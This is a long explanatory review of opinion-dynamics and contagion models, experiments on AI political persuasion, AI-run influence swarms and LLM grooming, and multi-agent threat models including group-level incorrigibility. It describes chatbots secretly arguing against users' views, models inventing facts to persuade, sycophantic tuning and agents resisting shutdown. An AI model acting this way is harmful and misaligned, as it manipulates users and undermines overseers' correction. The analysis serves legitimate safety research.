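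If listening is always mutual and people trust everyone they listen to equally, a person's influence is proportional to the number of people they listen to. For example, in a village of 1,000, the mayor might average everybody's opinion, including her own, while each villager averages only their own and the mayor's. The mayor then has about a third of all the influence, 500 times as much as any villager, even though she listens to everyone. Adding more villagers barely changes her share.

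If individual guesses are typically off by 30, an equally weighted average of 1,000 guesses is typically off by about 1, but the village's final answer is off by about 10. The same problem arises when a small group gets a steady share of everyone's attention, even if some people hear from that group only through others. Golub and Jackson found that how quickly a crowd agrees is unrelated to whether it is wise.

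People in this model can reach the truth even though they never notice when two friends are repeating the same source. This result depends on everyone starting with a guess. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers networks where many people start with no opinion. The final answer may then reflect only a fraction of what people knew at the start, even in a network where they would otherwise reach the truth.

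People's influence also depends on when they decide. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) models people who decide one after another instead of updating together, and those who go early have too much influence on the rest. Adding links can then make mistakes more likely, whereas in a large DeGroot network it doesn't affect how likely they are.

### Keeping part of a first opinion

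In a connected DeGroot network whose opinions settle, everyone ends up agreeing, which is not how most arguments end. In the 1990s, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen changed the model so that people stay partly attached to their first opinion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) calls the strength of this attachment stubbornness, $\theta$, which runs from 0 to 1:

$$x_i(t+1)=(1-\theta_i)\sum_j W_{ij}\,x_j(t)+\theta_i\,x_i(0)$$

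As before, $W_{ij}$ is the trust that person $i$ places in person $j$. Suppose two people start at 0 and 100 and listen only to each other. If both have a stubbornness of 0.5, they settle at about 33 and 67. Even with a stubbornness of 0.1, they settle at about 47 and 53.

If only the person at 100 is stubborn, however slightly, both end up at 100, because nothing anchors the other person to their first opinion and they move a little closer to 100 in every round. A small difference in stubbornness can therefore matter more than a large difference in how many people listen. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that the opinion anchoring a stubborn person doesn't have to be their own first one and could come from the media instead.

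### Thresholds

Averaging suits opinions, which can shift by degrees, but a decision such as whether to join a strike is yes or no. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) models such decisions by giving each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. Its main example is a riot, where the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. People's thresholds differ because some want to riot more than others or have less to lose from an arrest.

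A crowd of 100 people could have one person with each threshold from 0 to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 would break a window, the person with threshold 1 would join, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 were rioting. If the person with threshold 1 were replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window would still be broken, but nobody else would join.

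The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. He argued that a crowd's behaviour is poor evidence of what its members want.

If $F(x)$ is the share of people whose threshold is at most $x$, the share rioting in each round follows from the share in the round before:

$$r(t+1)=F[r(t)]$$

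The riot stops growing when $F(r)=r$. Smoother mixes of thresholds can be just as sensitive to small changes. If the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, the riot stops at about four people. With a standard deviation of 13, almost everybody joins, because slightly more people have thresholds low enough to get it started.

Real people are less exact about when they act, and this can make a crowd easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated groups of 100 drawn at random from a population close to that tipping point. When people followed their thresholds strictly, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed to. When people deviated from their thresholds about 3 percent of the time, every group reached full participation, mostly within 25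 rounds. Someone who acts too early can fill a gap in the thresholds, as a single impulsive person would in Granovetter's second crowd. Groups of ten stayed unpredictable because fewer people in them acted too early.

### Complex contagion

In Granovetter's riot model, everyone can see what everyone else is doing, but people usually see only what their friends and neighbours do, so the spread of a behaviour also depends on who knows whom. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish two kinds of spread. In a simple contagion, one source is enough, as with a cold or a football score. In a complex contagion, a person needs to see the behaviour in at least two other people, so repeated exposure to the same friend is not enough.

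People have several reasons to wait for a second person to do something before they join in. A strike is more likely to succeed if more people join, and a strange story is easier to believe when it comes from two people. Unusual clothes are less embarrassing once a few friends wear them. Excitement also builds when people gather.

For simple contagions, the most useful links are long ties, which connect people who have no friends in common. A villager with a cousin in the city hears about factory jobs that no neighbour knows of. But a long tie usually provides only one source, and a complex contagion needs more than one.

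In a simple example, ten people form a circle, each knows the two nearest people on either side, and a person takes up a new habit once two acquaintances have it. If two adjacent people start, the next person on each side knows both of them and joins, and the habit reaches everyone in four rounds. If one of these links on each side is replaced with a link from the pair to a stranger across the circle, the people next to the pair and the strangers each know only one person with the habit. Nobody else then joins unless both new links lead to the same stranger.

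Centola and Macy concluded that complex contagions need wide bridges, meaning several links between the same two neighbourhoods.

### The health forum experiment

Centola (2010) tested this in *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*. The study recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants could not contact their buddies, but received an email whenever one registered for a new health forum. Nobody outside the experiment knew of the forum, so participants could not have heard about it from advertising or other friends.

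Centola ran six trials, each with two networks of the same size, between 98 and 144 people. In one network, a person's buddies tended to be buddies with each other, while in the other the links were random. Registration for the forum started with a single person in each network, and Centola tracked its spread for three weeks. On average, 53.8 percent of people registered in the clustered networks and 38.3 percent in the random ones. Registration also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. People were more likely to register after a second email than after one, and a third raised the likelihood a little further.

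Centola assigned people to networks at random, which rules out the possibility that the clustered groups simply contained people who were more interested in health. But the thresholds cannot have been strict, because each network had only one starting person, so the first people to register must have heard from only one buddy.

### Later work on long ties

Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018), in *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, gave people in the circle model a small chance of adopting a behaviour after contact with just one adopter. In a simulated network of 1,000 people, a chance above 0.74 percent per round was enough for the behaviour to spread faster with long ties than without them. The behaviour first spreads slowly along the circle through these rare early adoptions. Once it covers a long enough stretch, two people in that stretch are likely to have long ties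 to the same distant person, and the behaviour spreads to that person.

Long ties speed the spread of a behaviour only if there are enough of them and people stick with the behaviour. Replacing only a few local links with long ties slows the spread, because it breaks up neighbourhoods without creating enough double links across the circle. Early adopters who soon give up do not help the behaviour spread. In simulations on hundreds of real social networks, contagions spread faster when Eckles and colleagues added random links than when they added links between friends of friends.

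Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, looked for the point at which clustering stops helping a contagion spread. Clustered links reach fewer people than random links do, but reach them more than once. For example, two adopters with four links each would reach eight people in a random network, and each person would hear from one adopter. In a clustered network they would reach four people, who would each hear from both.

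If the first contact persuades 10 percent of people and the second persuades 60 percent of the rest, the random network gains 0.8 adopters on average and the clustered one about 2.6. If the first contact persuades 40 percent instead, the random network gains 3.2 and the clustered one only about 3.0. The second contact is still more persuasive than the first, but not by enough to make up for the clustered network reaching half as many people.

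Wan and colleagues found that, even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks did at least 5 percent better in no more than 22 percent of the combinations they simulated. Centola's result is possible in their model but not typical. Clustering mattered less when people had more neighbours or stayed influential for longer.

A second friend can still make a difference. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) analysed a nationwide marketing experiment in which a company encouraged either one or two of a person's friends to share a coupon for mobile data. Two friends had more effect than two independent chances of persuasion would explain. So people respond to reinforcement, but it doesn't follow that a campaign should concentrate on tight groups of friends.

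### Overturning a convention

The studies described so far concern the spread of something new, but in 2018 Damon Centola, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Andrea Baronchelli tested how many people it takes to replace a group's existing convention. They put 194 people into ten online groups to play a version of the naming game. Paired players saw a picture of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not.

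Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added a minority, between 15 and 35 percent of the group, who always used a different one. Minorities below about 25 percent failed to change the group's choice, but with minorities of that size or larger, most of the others switched. In one comparison, the successful minority had only one more person than the unsuccessful one.

*Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* puts the threshold at about 20 percent, but ten groups of 20 to 30 people are too few to estimate it precisely. The players also had no reason to care which name the group adopted. The threshold would presumably be higher for a convention that people value or that benefits those in charge. In Friedkin-Johnsen terms, the added people were completely stubborn and the others were hardly stubborn at all.

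### The music market

Even without a stubborn minority, a few early choices can set a group's direction. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which 14,341 visitors to a music website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others among eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often people in their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads.

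The song "Lockdown" by the band 52metro came first in one of the eight worlds and 40th in another, so popularity did not depend only on quality. Visitors who could not see download counts ranked the song in the middle. When people could see the counts, popular songs were more popular and unpopular ones less so. Both the differences between worlds and the gap between popular and unpopular songs grew when the site listed songs in order of downloads.

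The best songs rarely did very badly and the worst rarely did very well, but almost any other result was possible. In a later experiment, Salganik and Watts reversed the rankings so that the least popular songs looked like hits. Most songs then did as well or as badly as their false ranking suggested, though some of the best ones gradually recovered. Macy and Evtushenko cite the original experiment as evidence that group outcomes can depend heavily on the chance decisions of the first people to choose.

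### The Facebook voting experiment

On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, about 60 million Facebook users saw a message encouraging them to vote. It had an "I Voted" button and showed pictures of up to six friends who had already clicked it. About 611,000 users saw the message without the pictures, and about 613,000 saw no message. Robert Bond, James Fowler and colleagues, who ran the experiment with Facebook, checked public voting records for roughly 6 million of these people.

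Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among users who saw the message with their friends' faces than among those who saw no message. The message without faces had no detectable effect. People were also about 0.22 percentage points more likely to vote for each close friend who had received the message with faces. The message produced an estimated 60,000 extra votes directly and 280,000 more through friends.

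The evidence for the direct effect is stronger. The effect on friends is harder to measure because about 98 percent of users received the version with faces, so people differed little in how many of their friends had seen it. A repeat of the experiment at the 2012 presidential election also found that the message raised turnout, both among the people who received it and among their close friends. The 340,000 votes amounted to about 0.14 percent of the voting-age population, which is enough to decide a very close election but is a small effect for a message sent to 60 million people.

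### Small effects and short chains

Changing whom people vote for seems even harder than getting them to vote. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact. Their best estimate of the average effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. Contact long before election day sometimes worked, but the effect usually faded. In 2020, Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on political advertisements. The advertisements moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

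These experiments mostly measured the effect of a single campaign message, which may be smaller than that of years of conversation with friends. But the evidence on sharing also gives little support to the idea that most things spread through long chains of people. In 2012, Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein examined seven kinds of online spread, including the spread of news stories and videos. Most cascades ended with the first person or the people directly connected to them. Even the largest cascades often consisted mostly of people who had adopted directly from a few dominant sources.

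Such chains have a reproduction number well below 1. If each adopter brings in 0.2 others on average, 1,000 people who start on their own lead to only about 250 more adopters, however long the process runs. In that case, reaching more people at the start increases adoption more than finding people who are good at passing things on.

Clustering can also keep cascades small. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* reports that users of the news-sharing site Digg often saw a story several times because their contacts overlapped, but the extra exposures had little effect. Suri and Watts (2011) found no detectable effect of network shape in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*. Groups of 24 people decided how much to contribute to funds they shared with their neighbours, and average contributions were about the same in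 all five networks, from separate cliques to random links. When Suri and Watts added artificial players who always contributed everything, only those players' direct neighbours became more generous.

### Influence or similarity

Much of the evidence that people influence their friends comes from observational studies. As with AI agents, friends can behave alike without influencing each other. Something else may affect them both, or they may have become friends because they were already alike, which sociologists call homophily.

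In 2007, Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler reported that a person's chance of becoming obese rose by 57 percent if a friend became obese. Ethan Cohen-Cole and Jason Fletcher then applied similar methods to acne, headaches and height among teenagers, and found that these seemed to spread between friends too. Friends don't affect each other's height, so the methods could detect influence where there was none. The original comparison was therefore weak evidence that obesity spreads socially, although it may still do so.

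In 2009, Sinan Aral, Lev Muchnik and Arun Sundararajan used data on 27 million people in an instant-messaging network to estimate how much similarity between friends is mistaken for influence. They compared people whose friends had adopted a new mobile service with otherwise similar people whose friends had not. Simpler methods overstated influence by 300 to 700 percent. The comparison can only account for similarities that researchers have measured.

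The same doubt applies to apparent cases of complex contagion. In March 2013, about 3 million Facebook users changed their profile picture to an equals sign to support same-sex marriage. *The Diffusion of Support in an Online Social Movement*, by State and Adamic, found that most had seen several friends do so first, as a threshold model would predict. But supporters of same-sex marriage often have friends who support it too, and anyone who logged in late would have seen several changed pictures whether or not they needed persuading. State and Adamic also found that demographic traits and a person's general habit of changing their picture mattered.

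Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning what people see. Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, did so on Twitter, using automated accounts to introduce new hashtags. They found that people exposed to a hashtag by several accounts were more likely to adopt it than if each exposure had an independent chance of leading to adoption. Using a hashtag takes almost no effort, though, and there is much less experimental evidence on how political attitudes spread between people who know each other. Larson and Lewis (2026), in *Networks shape political attitude change*, mapped the social networks of 16 Ugandan villages and surveyed residents before and after an exercise meant to improve their attitudes towards nearby refugees. They note that researchers still know little about how the effects of such efforts depend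 on people's social networks.

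## What AI agents change in human persuasion networks

AI can change how people influence one another in three ways. A chatbot can try to persuade someone in a one-to-one conversation. Accounts run by AI can pose as separate people and make an opinion look more common than it is. People can also repeat what a chatbot wrote, which spreads it to others who never used the chatbot and adds it to the text that later models learn from. Experiments on one-to-one persuasion have involved tens of thousands of people, but there is much less evidence on the other two.

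### Persuasion by a chatbot

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, which tested 19 language models on 707 political issues and collected almost 77,000 responses from UK adults. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. They were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

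Training a model to persuade and telling it to use plenty of facts increased its persuasiveness the most. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than one point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, but it found none from interaction either. The results may differ because a gain of about three points from interaction is hard to detect without a very large sample.

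The more persuasive models were also less accurate. With the most persuasive combination of methods, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 percent across all conditions. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The inaccurate claims do not seem to be what made the models more persuasive, because telling a model to make up facts did not increase its persuasiveness. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects models start inventing facts when they run out of accurate ones.

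Opinions about well-known candidates are harder to change. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues had about 2,300 Americans chat with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. According to Waldron, the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters moved by about 10 points. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told every model to stick to facts.

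### Comparison with expert persuaders

Current models are more persuasive than experienced human persuaders, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance, but AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than they did. After 43 of the debaters had practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, it still beat them by 4.1 points.

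The gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, those that made more claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were accurate. The people being persuaded could barely tell which partners had been inaccurate. The limits on the AI changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the drop in claims may not be what closed the gap.

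The effects faded with time, as researchers found when they contacted participants again:

| What the AI tried to change | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Views on UK policies, 2025 study | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Support for US candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Views on UK policies, 2026 study | 5–10 months | About 14% |
| Charity donations | About 4.5 months | None detectable |

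In the 2026 policy study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

An action taken right after a conversation still counts even if the opinion behind it later fades. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people, in which AI conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Arguing with facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight methods at getting people to sign. Signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause, so AI may be better at mobilising supporters than its effect on opinions suggests. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and participants were paid to take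 part.

### Chatbots in everyday use

In all of these experiments, people had agreed to a conversation they might never have started on their own, so critics argue that the effects would shrink in ordinary life, where attention is scarce. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. Whenever universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) came up naturally, the chatbot secretly argued against the views of some of these users.

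After eight weeks, the secret arguments had moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open conversation at the end of the experiment moved a different group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret arguments shifted answers by 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, and the open conversation shifted them by 21.

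The main limit was that the chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of people in the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis in which elections or voting came up in about one in 200 US conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

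But opportunity doesn't explain the whole gap. Among people who had received at least one of the arguments, the estimated effect was still only 0.068 standard deviations. A typical secret conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Timing also exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the secret arguments were weeks old. The effect looked larger, at about 0.14, among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the last day.

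People may also resist a chatbot they think is manipulating them. Those who received the secret arguments were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it. They used it as much as the others did, but this is weak evidence because the researchers were paying everyone to use it. Knowing that the persuader is an AI does not seem to be enough protection. Participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), and many changed their views anyway.

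The field experiment is good evidence that a company could not easily change its users' politics with one hidden instruction. It doesn't rule out effects from a model trained to persuade or one that people consult more often about politics. Even a small effect could matter if one chatbot pushed millions of people the same way, whereas human campaigners on opposite sides partly cancel each other out. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect of this size could matter in a close election, but they expect smaller effects on issues where people already have firm views.

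### False majorities

Artificial accounts can influence people without a long conversation, by making it seem that many others agree. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) call this false impression of wide agreement synthetic consensus. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, pursue a shared aim while varying what they write, adapt to reactions, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms.

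Older bots mostly posted the same text over and over, which made them easy to recognise. A language model can write as a retired nurse in a gardening group and a young father in a football forum, and keep up both identities for months. If both later repeat the same rumour about a candidate, a reader who follows both groups seems to have two independent sources. Real members who believe the rumour then pass it on.

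Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI agents posing as people destroys the independence that makes a crowd's judgement valuable. They add that exposing the swarm may not undo the harm, because people may start to distrust real accounts and accuse genuine critics of being bots.

How far such accounts can move opinion depends on how firmly people hold their own views. Suppose everyone in a community starts at 0 on some question and a group of artificial accounts always says 1. In each round, people give a weight of 0.5 to their first view, 0.4 to their peers' current view and 0.1 to the accounts:

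$$x(t+1)=0.5\times0+0.4\,x(t)+0.1\times1$$

The community's opinion moves to 0.1, then 0.14 and 0.156, and settles at $0.1/0.6\approx0.17$. The accounts' direct influence contributes 0.1 of this, and the rest comes from people passing that influence on to their peers.

Now suppose people have no first view to hold on to, and the weight of 0.5 goes to their peers instead:

$$x(t+1)=0.9\,x(t)+0.1\times1$$

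Opinion passes 0.5 after seven rounds, reaches 0.9 after 22, and ends at 1. Halving the weight people give the accounts, and giving the difference to their peers, only delays this. If people also kept giving weight to their initial views, the same change would lower the final opinion from 0.17 to about 0.09.

This is the Friedkin-Johnsen model with fully stubborn artificial members. It suggests that false majorities are most dangerous on questions where people have no view yet, such as a new rumour or an unfamiliar candidate. The model assumes that everyone sees the accounts and that nobody opposes them. If a rival group of accounts with the same weight always said 0, the community without initial views would settle at 0.5.

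Getting people to see fake accounts has been difficult. Schroeder and colleagues cite research on Russia's Internet Research Agency, which ran fake accounts on Twitter during the 2016 US election. Only 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and the researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. AI removes the cost of employing people to write posts, but cheaper posts don't necessarily reach more people. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as possibilities that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate content.

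### Campaigns seen so far

Real campaigns already use parts of this approach. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence service that used Claude to write posts and to decide when its fake accounts should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The service resembles a swarm more closely than a campaign that uses AI only for writing does.

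In June 2026, OpenAI described accounts, probably from China, that had generated comments claiming that data centres were raising American families' electricity bills. It named the campaign "Data Center Bandwagon" in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. In October, OpenAI attributed two more operations to Russia and Iran in *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. These used invented journalists, a false think tank and mass commenting.

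Another Russian campaign still relied heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed institute in Israel whose website claimed to have experts such as Noam Chomsky. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. OpenAI checked 36 articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Most posts got few views, though the campaign's Telegram channels typically had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The operators asked for individual posts, so the campaign lacked the autonomy that Schroeder and colleagues include in their definition.

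Simpler bots can also fake popularity. A Bloomberg investigation, quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), found that Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fake videos before the 2026 midterm elections. Some of the videos used AI-generated versions of Robert De Niro and Cher to attack Democrats. False popularity changed what people downloaded in the music experiments, but we can't tell from the inflated counts how many real people watched or believed these videos.

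A simulation suggests that AI could take over more of the coordination. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network in which ten AI agents promoted a fictitious candidate to forty others and could coordinate without human direction. But the forty were also AI agents, so the simulation shows little about the effect on people.

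DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but that the campaigns' effect on public opinion remains uncertain. Public reports cannot settle this, because AI companies can describe only the campaigns they have caught, and clumsy campaigns are probably easier to catch.

### Feedback between people and AI

In a feedback loop, AI output changes what people think or write, and their changed behaviour then shapes what AI produces. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published experiments on such loops in 2024. In one, people looked briefly at groups of faces and judged whether the faces were happier or sadder on average. They chose "sadder" about 53 percent of the time. An AI system trained on their answers chose it about 65 percent of the time. When new participants saw the AI's judgements, their own share of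 "sadder" answers rose from about 50 to 56 percent. Answers did not drift this way when participants saw other people's judgements instead.

An AI system can amplify a small bias because it picks the most likely answer. If 53 out of 100 people call an ambiguous picture sad, a program that always gives the most common answer will call it sad every time. The participants in the experiment cared little about their judgements, and would presumably be harder to influence on questions that mattered to them.

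People also pick up words from AI outside the laboratory. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of academic talks and podcasts and found that speakers used words typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "meticulous", more often after its release. Some speakers may have been reading from scripts that ChatGPT helped write. People also adopt words much more easily than beliefs, and Spiro found no clear AI influence on human forecasts.

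Members of some online communities, however, spread beliefs that chatbots generated. In September 2025, Adele Lopez described a pattern on Reddit and other sites that journalists later called Spiralism. Users, mostly of GPT-4o, posted manifestos their chatbots had written about awakening, recursion and spirals. Some shared "seeds", prompts that others could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar personality. Other texts were meant for future models that might learn from them.

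In these communities, people carried ideas from one chatbot to the next. The ideas could keep spreading after a chatbot lost its context, because its user had kept the text and could paste it into a new conversation. Files served the same purpose for AI agents in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Lopez's evidence is mainly public posts, which show that such texts circulated but not how many readers came to believe them. People already drawn to these ideas may also have found one another, much as similar agents gathered in the same forums on Moltbook.

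A feedback loop through training takes months because a model has to learn from what people published, but a chatbot that searches the web can repeat a new claim within a day. On 20 October 2026, a fake video accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, and researchers linked it to a Russian group called Storm-1516. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools were repeating the accusation by the next morning. Google's search summary cited pages that did not mention it. Few reliable sources had covered the claim by then, so the tools had little information to weigh against it.

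The group may not have been trying to reach chatbots, but others apparently are. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers, which suggests that the articles are meant for the programs that collect training data.

### Influence that nobody intends

A loop can also start without a campaign. Suppose a chatbot's training data has left it slightly biased toward a wrong answer to a health question. Thousands of people ask the question and get much the same reply because they are using the same model. They mention it to friends in good faith. If a person has six friends and each has a 30 percent chance of having asked, there is a 58 percent chance that at least two of them have. The person then hears the same advice from two friends who have never met and reasonably takes this as confirmation, though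 both got it from the same chatbot.

Some of those friends post the advice online, where it can enter the next model's training data. Nobody has lied or tried to persuade anyone, and the usual signs of a campaign, such as fake accounts posting at the same time, would be missing. The people who asked the chatbot came to agree through a common cause, like agents that all follow the same outdated manual, while their friends came to agree through social influence.

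Commercial pressure can produce a similar result. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company had started using users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal, and concluded that this had probably contributed. People tend to like agreement, so training on their ratings can produce a chatbot that strengthens whatever they already believe. It is unknown whether this update helped the spiral communities grow.

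Evidence for a complete loop, from a model to the public and back to a later model, is still indirect. In 2025, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and found that the diversity of ideas fell after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. A feedback loop would produce this drop, but so could a change in who used ChatGPT or what they used it for.

### When artificial participants help

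Adding artificial members to a group can also make it work better. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis published an experiment in 2017 with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Each player had to choose a colour that none of their neighbours had, and the group succeeded only when every player had done so. Players could see only their neighbours' colours, so a group could get stuck with a conflict even when everyone had made the best choice available to them.

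The researchers added three simple bots to some of the networks. Bots that held central positions and occasionally chose a colour at random cut the median time to a solution by 55.6 percent. A random choice could briefly make matters worse, but it forced people nearby to reconsider and so freed the group from a dead end. The bots also changed how people played with one another, which spread the benefit beyond the bots' immediate neighbours. The bots had no language or opinions, and the game had a solution that everybody wanted, which political disputes rarely have.

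Language models can also help with disagreements. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues tested a system that took the opinions of people in small groups, wrote a statement the group might accept, and revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. Velez and colleagues also cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average. Chatbots can quickly supply many relevant facts, which is useful when the facts are right but also made inaccurate chatbots persuasive in the political experiments.

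## How threat models change when the collective is the unit

A threat model describes what could cause harm, what abilities it would have, how the harm would happen, and how people would notice. Most threat models for advanced AI cover a single system. In these, a company trains a model with a hidden flaw or a dangerous skill, and people try to detect it before it does damage. When many agents interact, the source of harm, its abilities, its route, and the ways to notice it all change.

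| Question | Single system | Collective |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | A model has a harmful goal or habit, or someone misuses it. | Agents interact harmfully, even if each behaves acceptably alone. |
| Abilities | What the model can do with its own tools | What the agents can do by pooling information, access and working time |
| Goals | The model pursues one goal, possibly a hidden one, across many tasks. | Members have different goals, adopt a shared one along the way, or cause harm that none of them wants. |
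| Route | The model deceives its overseers or escapes their control. | A behaviour spreads, many copies respond to one trigger, or competition punishes restraint. |
| Warning signs | Dangerous skills in tests, or deceptive reasoning in a transcript | Unplanned channels, a new division of labour, or many agents changing course at once |
| Who can intervene | The company that runs the model can stop or retrain it. | Companies, users and platforms may each control only some of the agents. |

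In the naming game, Flint and colleagues used the recorded choices of a single agent to predict what thousands of agents would settle on. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) claims that nobody can predict behaviours such as covert collusion by analysing agents in isolation, which is too strong as a general rule. But Flint and colleagues also had to know how the agents would meet and what each would remember, which a single-system threat model leaves out.

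Intervention may be the hardest part. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran every agent and could have shut them all down. Agents in an open market have many principals, and even afterwards it may be unclear who was responsible. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) proves that no scheme can divide responsibility fairly among individuals in some groups where highly autonomous agents and people influence one another in a loop. The paper defines a fair scheme as one that holds participants responsible only for what they helped cause and could foresee, and whose shares add up to full responsibility. Roughly, if four participants could each foresee less than a quarter of the outcome, their shares cannot add up to the whole.

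The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that courts can already hold several defendants jointly liable for a harm that nobody can divide among them. Responsibility also differs from control, since an operator can switch off an agent without having foreseen its behaviour.

### Corrigible agents in an incorrigible group

Many safety properties are not compositional, meaning that a group can lack them even when every member has them. For example, customer service agents that each respect their own credit limit can together exceed the company's cap. An attacker can also split a harmful task into steps that look harmless to the agents carrying them out. Anderson adds that people may be able to monitor each agent but not the group.

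The best-studied case is corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by people. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) compares an incorrigible system to an employee crafty enough to block every attempt to fire them. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that a group can be incorrigible even if every agent in it would be corrigible alone.

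The analysis starts from a game that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017. An agent can act, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. Acting produces a benefit $u$, which may be negative, and switching off produces zero. The agent is unsure what $u$ is, but the person knows. If the person always decided correctly, waiting could never be worse than acting, because the person would block every harmful action and allow every useful one.

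Real people make mistakes, so waiting has a cost. Suppose the agent's belief about $u$ follows a bell curve with average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\beta$ measure how error-prone the person is. The agent then prefers to wait exactly when

$$|\mu|\le\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

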